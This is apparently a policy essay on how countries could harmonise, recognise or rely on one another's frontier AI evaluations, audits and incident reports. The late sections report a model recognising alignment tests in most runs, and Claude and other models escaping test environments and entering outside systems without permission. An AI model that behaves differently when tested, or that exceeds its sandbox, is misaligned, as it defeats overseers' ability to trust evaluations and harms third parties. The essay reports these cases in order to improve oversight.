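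Disagreements between graders can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 800, fulfils 100 and gives vague, partly useful answers to the other 100. A grader who counts the vague answers as safe gives it 90%, and one who counts them as unsafe gives it 80%. If a country required 85%, the model would pass with the first grader and fail with the second.

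The third test, published in July 2025, was of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. The aim was to develop good practice for testing agents, not to decide whether any model was fit for release.

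The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, belongs to the network but is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third tests. Britain also made separate agreements in 2026 with Germany and with Australia's institute, according to the AI Security Institute, but neither country has many frontier developers.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the network because it obliges developers to evaluate their models. For models with systemic risk, developers must use standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The code of practice adds that qualified outside evaluators should normally take part. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

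In the United States, the White House obtained its auditor commitments through an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board members oversees the rest. President Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

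In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. No European or Chinese developer signed the agreement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They report to a committee of the company's own board, so a foreign government may never see what they find.

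Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises the law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, developers above the same revenue and computation thresholds as in California must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

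The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has a safety framework that meets the law and whether it follows that framework. The law lets the developer decide how much risk is too much. A company could therefore pass with a lax framework or fail by breaking the rules of a demanding one. Governments abroad could still find the published reports useful, because they can read them without the developer's permission.

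Britain's Manchester Compact is the newest and least developed proposal. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree in 2027 that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and the public must be able to trust that AI does good. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

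Unlike the network, the G20 includes China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both China and the United States to take part. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a British AI law. This leaves Britain poorly placed to ask for independent checks, since it does not require them at home.

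### Four things countries could make common

Suppose two countries both worry that a chatbot could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They could agree on the *test method*, which includes the questions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the way to grade its answers. They could agree on the *evidence required before release*, such as whether an automatic test is enough or the developer also needs a trial with human volunteers. They could set a shared *threshold for refusing release*, which is the test result at which they would block a model. And they could agree on *incident reporting*, so that both learn quickly when someone misuses the model.

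Most existing cooperation is on evaluation methods. This saves work, because a developer that has run a test for one country does not have to run a slightly different one for the next. But developers still have most of their incentive to launch where review is lighter.

In the earlier example, a product earns $10 million a month in a lightly regulated country during a 12-month review in a strict one. Suppose testing takes two of those months, and the developer spends the other ten strengthening its safeguards until the model meets the strict country's threshold. If both countries adopt the same test, the developer saves two months, and its gain from launching first in the lightly regulated country falls from $120 million to $100 million. If they also adopt the same threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards before launching in either country, and the gain disappears. A common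 test without a common threshold could even help a developer plan a staggered launch, since it could use a single score to see which countries it could enter immediately.

Governments outside China have set almost no risk thresholds that they could harmonize. Under both the EU code and the Illinois law, the developer decides which risks are acceptable, although the EU's AI Office can object afterwards. Two companies in San Francisco may therefore apply very different thresholds, and each uses its own in every country. For now, a user's safety probably depends more on which developer they choose than on which country they are in.

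The EU code requires evidence on some risks that the American state laws leave out. Incident reporting also differs in timing and scope. The signed Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, not the 15 days listed in CSIS's comparison of state laws. The EU code sets an initial deadline of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

How each jurisdiction defines a reportable incident matters more than its deadline for reporting one. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU code, a serious security breach involving the weights is reportable even if nobody has been hurt. A developer could therefore have to report a theft to the EU within days but never to Illinois, even though the stolen model could do as much damage in either place.

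Countries can share incident reports without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. A country that receives a model late could also learn from faults reported elsewhere. Incident reporting is therefore easier to start with than shared risk thresholds, though it would do little to change where developers launch.

### Recognising each other's evaluations

Under mutual recognition, a developer would need only one successful evaluation to launch in every participating country. This would remove the delay from repeated reviews. It would also let the developer look for the easiest evaluator, as device makers could when a certificate from any notified body let them sell throughout the European market.

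The EU's AI regulatory sandboxes may encourage developers to seek lighter review within the EU. In a sandbox, a developer tests a new AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, mainly for high-risk systems, and the original deadline was August 2026. Ahern (2025) argues in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that national differences could lead to "sandbox arbitrage", in which developers choose the supervisor they expect to be easiest.

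Member states have reasons to compete. Ahern notes that governments see an early sandbox as a way to attract AI businesses, and that some sandboxes may become known as friendly to technology. Participating developers receive an exit report describing the tests and their results. Notified bodies and market authorities must take this report "positively into account". The Act also aims to give participation the same legal effect throughout the Union, so a report from a lenient sandbox could help a developer as much as one from a demanding sandbox.

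Choosing well brings limited benefits, however. A sandbox cannot certify a system, and other laws still apply during the tests. Participants that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines under the AI Act, but they can still be sued if they harm someone. They also have to show their systems to a regulator, which may find faults that a company testing alone could have kept quiet. Ahern expects some large companies to rely on their own lawyers and testers instead.

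There is little evidence yet of what developers do. When Ahern surveyed the member states' preparations in June 2025, Spain was already running a pilot that had accepted 12 of 44 applicants. There were more applicants than places, but that is not evidence that any of them had compared Spain with another country. Ahern's warning is a prediction based on the text of the Act and on experience with financial sandboxes and privacy law. It also applies mainly to companies that build high-risk applications, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

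Ahern calls for detailed common rules and close coordination rather than a single European sandbox. Mutual recognition of model evaluations would require the same. Countries would have to agree on what evidence to require and what threshold to apply, and check each other's evaluators. They could also assign an evaluator to each model so that developers couldn't choose their own. Doing all this would harmonise most of their rules.

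Illinois law includes a more cautious form of recognition. A developer can comply by following federal rules instead, but only if the state has found those rules at least roughly as strict on incident reports, catastrophic risk and independent audits. The White House accord would probably not qualify because, in the terms Mascellino describes, it provides for auditors but includes no duty to report incidents to a government. Recognition goes in one direction and extends only to federal rules, so an evaluation prepared for the EU's AI Office would not count.

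### Relying on an evaluation but keeping the right to refuse

With reliance, Canada might read a British evaluation, find that the testers had worked only in English, add a test in French and then decide whether to allow the model. The joint language test suggests that adding the French test would be sensible, and it would cost much less than a full evaluation.

This design leaves less room for arbitrage than mutual recognition. If a developer chose a lenient evaluator, the relying countries could notice the thin evidence and refuse to approve the model. The developer would then gain early sales only in the country that had approved it. That gain would still matter if the country were the United States, where many developers earn most of their revenue.

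A right to refuse a model is useful only to a government with the legal power to block it. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model after it goes on sale. Britain has some of the best evaluators in any government, which makes it the country best placed to judge a foreign evaluation. But it has no AI law under which it could stop a release, so it could do little if it found that the evaluation was bad.

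Relying on another country's evaluation also depends on having access to all of it. A published summary may omit the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, because criminals could use them. Governments would have to exchange such details in confidence, and the White House's temporary request to keep new models from British testers shows how easily that exchange can stop. While the request was in effect, a country that relied on early access would have had no evaluation to read.

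Delay is another difficulty. If a model stays competitive for six months, a relying country that takes two months to decide loses a third of that period. It could avoid most of this delay if the evaluator shared the evaluation as soon as it was finished, before the first launch. The wait would then be days, whereas a separate review might take months, and developers would have less reason to leave out small countries.

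Of the designs considered here, this one requires the least new law and fits the existing institutes best. It would not produce equal protection everywhere, because each country would keep its own threshold. A developer would still launch late in a country with a stricter threshold than others.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies or models. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforces them. National regulators would still license and inspect developers. Countries with leading developers might accept this more readily than inspections by foreigners, who could learn commercial secrets.

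Trade restrictions would enforce the certification scheme. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised AI chips to those countries. A country might have to apply these restrictions to stay certified. Trager and colleagues argue that this would solve a common problem with sanctions, where each country hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. A country that failed to enforce the rules would risk losing its own access to the market.

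Only this design directly targets companies that move to avoid regulation. A developer that relocated to an uncertified country would lose its customers in the certified ones, and the country that attracted it would lose chips and export markets. Developers could still choose the most lenient certified country, but the minimum standard would limit how lenient it could be.

Trager and colleagues borrow features from three existing bodies, for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Shipping is a discouraging precedent. The International Maritime Organization has audited its member states since 2016, yet shipowners still register vessels in countries with weak inspection, so port authorities inspect foreign ships on arrival. By the same logic, an AI regulator would still need to evaluate some foreign models itself, even if their home country were certified.

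The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can check where a chip was made, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to write a car's braking software. A narrow ban on access to the models would be easier to enforce, although some users would evade it.

The size of the United States is a greater obstacle. If it stayed out, certified countries would have to ban a large share of American goods and software or admit that the rule did not apply to the country with the most powerful models. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding. That could work if the group included the United States, since other countries would want its chips and models. Otherwise, the group would have much less to withhold from countries that did not join.

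The scheme is also conditional on agreement about minimum standards. The 2023 proposal recommended settling the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, the organisation does not exist, and governments are still comparing ways to test a model.

### Reasons to wait before harmonising

Some of those tests may not be good enough to become a common requirement. In the network's own exercises, graders disagreed and translation could change a result. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November 2026 that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques could keep more capable systems safe. An international standard that took three years to negotiate would also describe tests for models several generations old.

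If every country uses the same test, they will all miss the same dangers. Suppose an evaluation misses 10% of dangerous models. A second, independent evaluation with the same miss rate would reduce the share missed by both to 1%. But if half of the missed models would pass any test of that kind, a second institute using the same kind of test would still leave about 5.3% undetected. To get most of the benefit of a second evaluation, countries need evaluators with different methods, and harmonisation would discourage such differences.

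When governments adopt different rules, they can also learn which ones work. Illinois will require audits that California does not, and the EU asks about risks that both states leave out. But comparing these places is less informative than it seems, because the same companies operate in all three. If an Illinois audit leads a developer to correct a model, Californians get the corrected model too, so comparing the two states can't measure the audit's effect. Researchers could learn more from the audit reports by counting how often auditors find problems that the developer had missed.

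Waiting can also make coordination harder. The 1998 device agreement between the EU and the United States failed partly because each side already had its own rules and reviewers had to learn both. AI laws are still new enough for governments to avoid some of this difficulty. They could agree now on how to describe tests and define incidents, which would make results comparable while leaving each country free to try different tests and thresholds. The objections to early harmonisation are much stronger for a fixed list of tests or a single pass mark than for a shared reporting form.

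### Models that recognise tests

A shared evaluation is of little use if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model will do something its developer would not want, such as evading a restriction, when given the opportunity.

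The model might have behaved just as well in ordinary use, without suspecting a test, but the results can no longer show whether it would. If the 96% held across 1,000 test runs, only 40 would remain in which the model had not considered that it was being tested. If it would misbehave in one out of 200 such runs, there would be about a four-in-five chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 40, and the evaluators might conclude that the model was safe.

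In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers had found the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its rules. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

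Common tests could make it easier for models to recognize that they are being tested. If ten countries use the same scenarios, developers will see them more often, and descriptions of them will end up in the training data of new models. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on how to design and grade a test while keeping the scenarios secret and changing them often. Each country could also write its own scenarios, which would preserve some independence between evaluations. But other countries would find secret scenarios harder to check, so they would have to trust the evaluator more.

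A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested weakens some evidence more than other evidence. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, it has that ability, whether or not it suspected a test. A failure to write one is less informative because the model might have held back. Good behaviour in an alignment evaluation is the least informative result, but it is the one a developer would most want other countries to accept.

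Regulators therefore also need evidence from after release. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which is based partly on 25 expert interviews, includes auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents in its account of oversight. If audits become less reliable, a country that recognises foreign audits but cannot see foreign incident reports will be relying on the weaker part of the evidence.

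### Models that companies keep for themselves

Most of these arrangements assume that a developer will eventually release its model. But a company can use a model only internally, for example to write code or design the next model. Such use is already substantial. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

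An AI model can put people outside the company developing it at risk before it is launched. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino notes that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. A review that begins when a company applies to sell a model would come too late for these cases.

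Existing rules cover internal use unevenly. The EU's duties apply to some internal use, but might not apply to a model used only for research. Under the White House accord, companies monitor models during training as well as deployment, though nobody can compel them to.

Illinois deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must cover it in its framework and send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new model. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for research or evaluation.

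Mutual recognition and reliance do not help much here, because both concern permission to enter a market. France can refuse to let a company sell a model in Paris, but that power does not apply if the company runs the model only in Texas. The certification scheme could reach further, since it would cover how the United States oversees development as well as sales. Without a similar scheme, other countries depend on American authorities to inspect American companies.

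The location of development could also matter more for models that companies use only internally. Without outside customers, a model is mainly subject to the rules of the places where the company trains and runs it. A developer could then gain by choosing a place without rules on internal use, although cheap electricity, chips and staff would probably still matter more.

Other governments could at least ask for reports of incidents, whether or not the model involved is on sale. Illinois will ask developers to state whether an incident was associated with internal use. The earlier text of the Illinois bill allowed the state to pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It did not list foreign regulators, even though a model that escapes from a company's computers could attack a hospital in any country.
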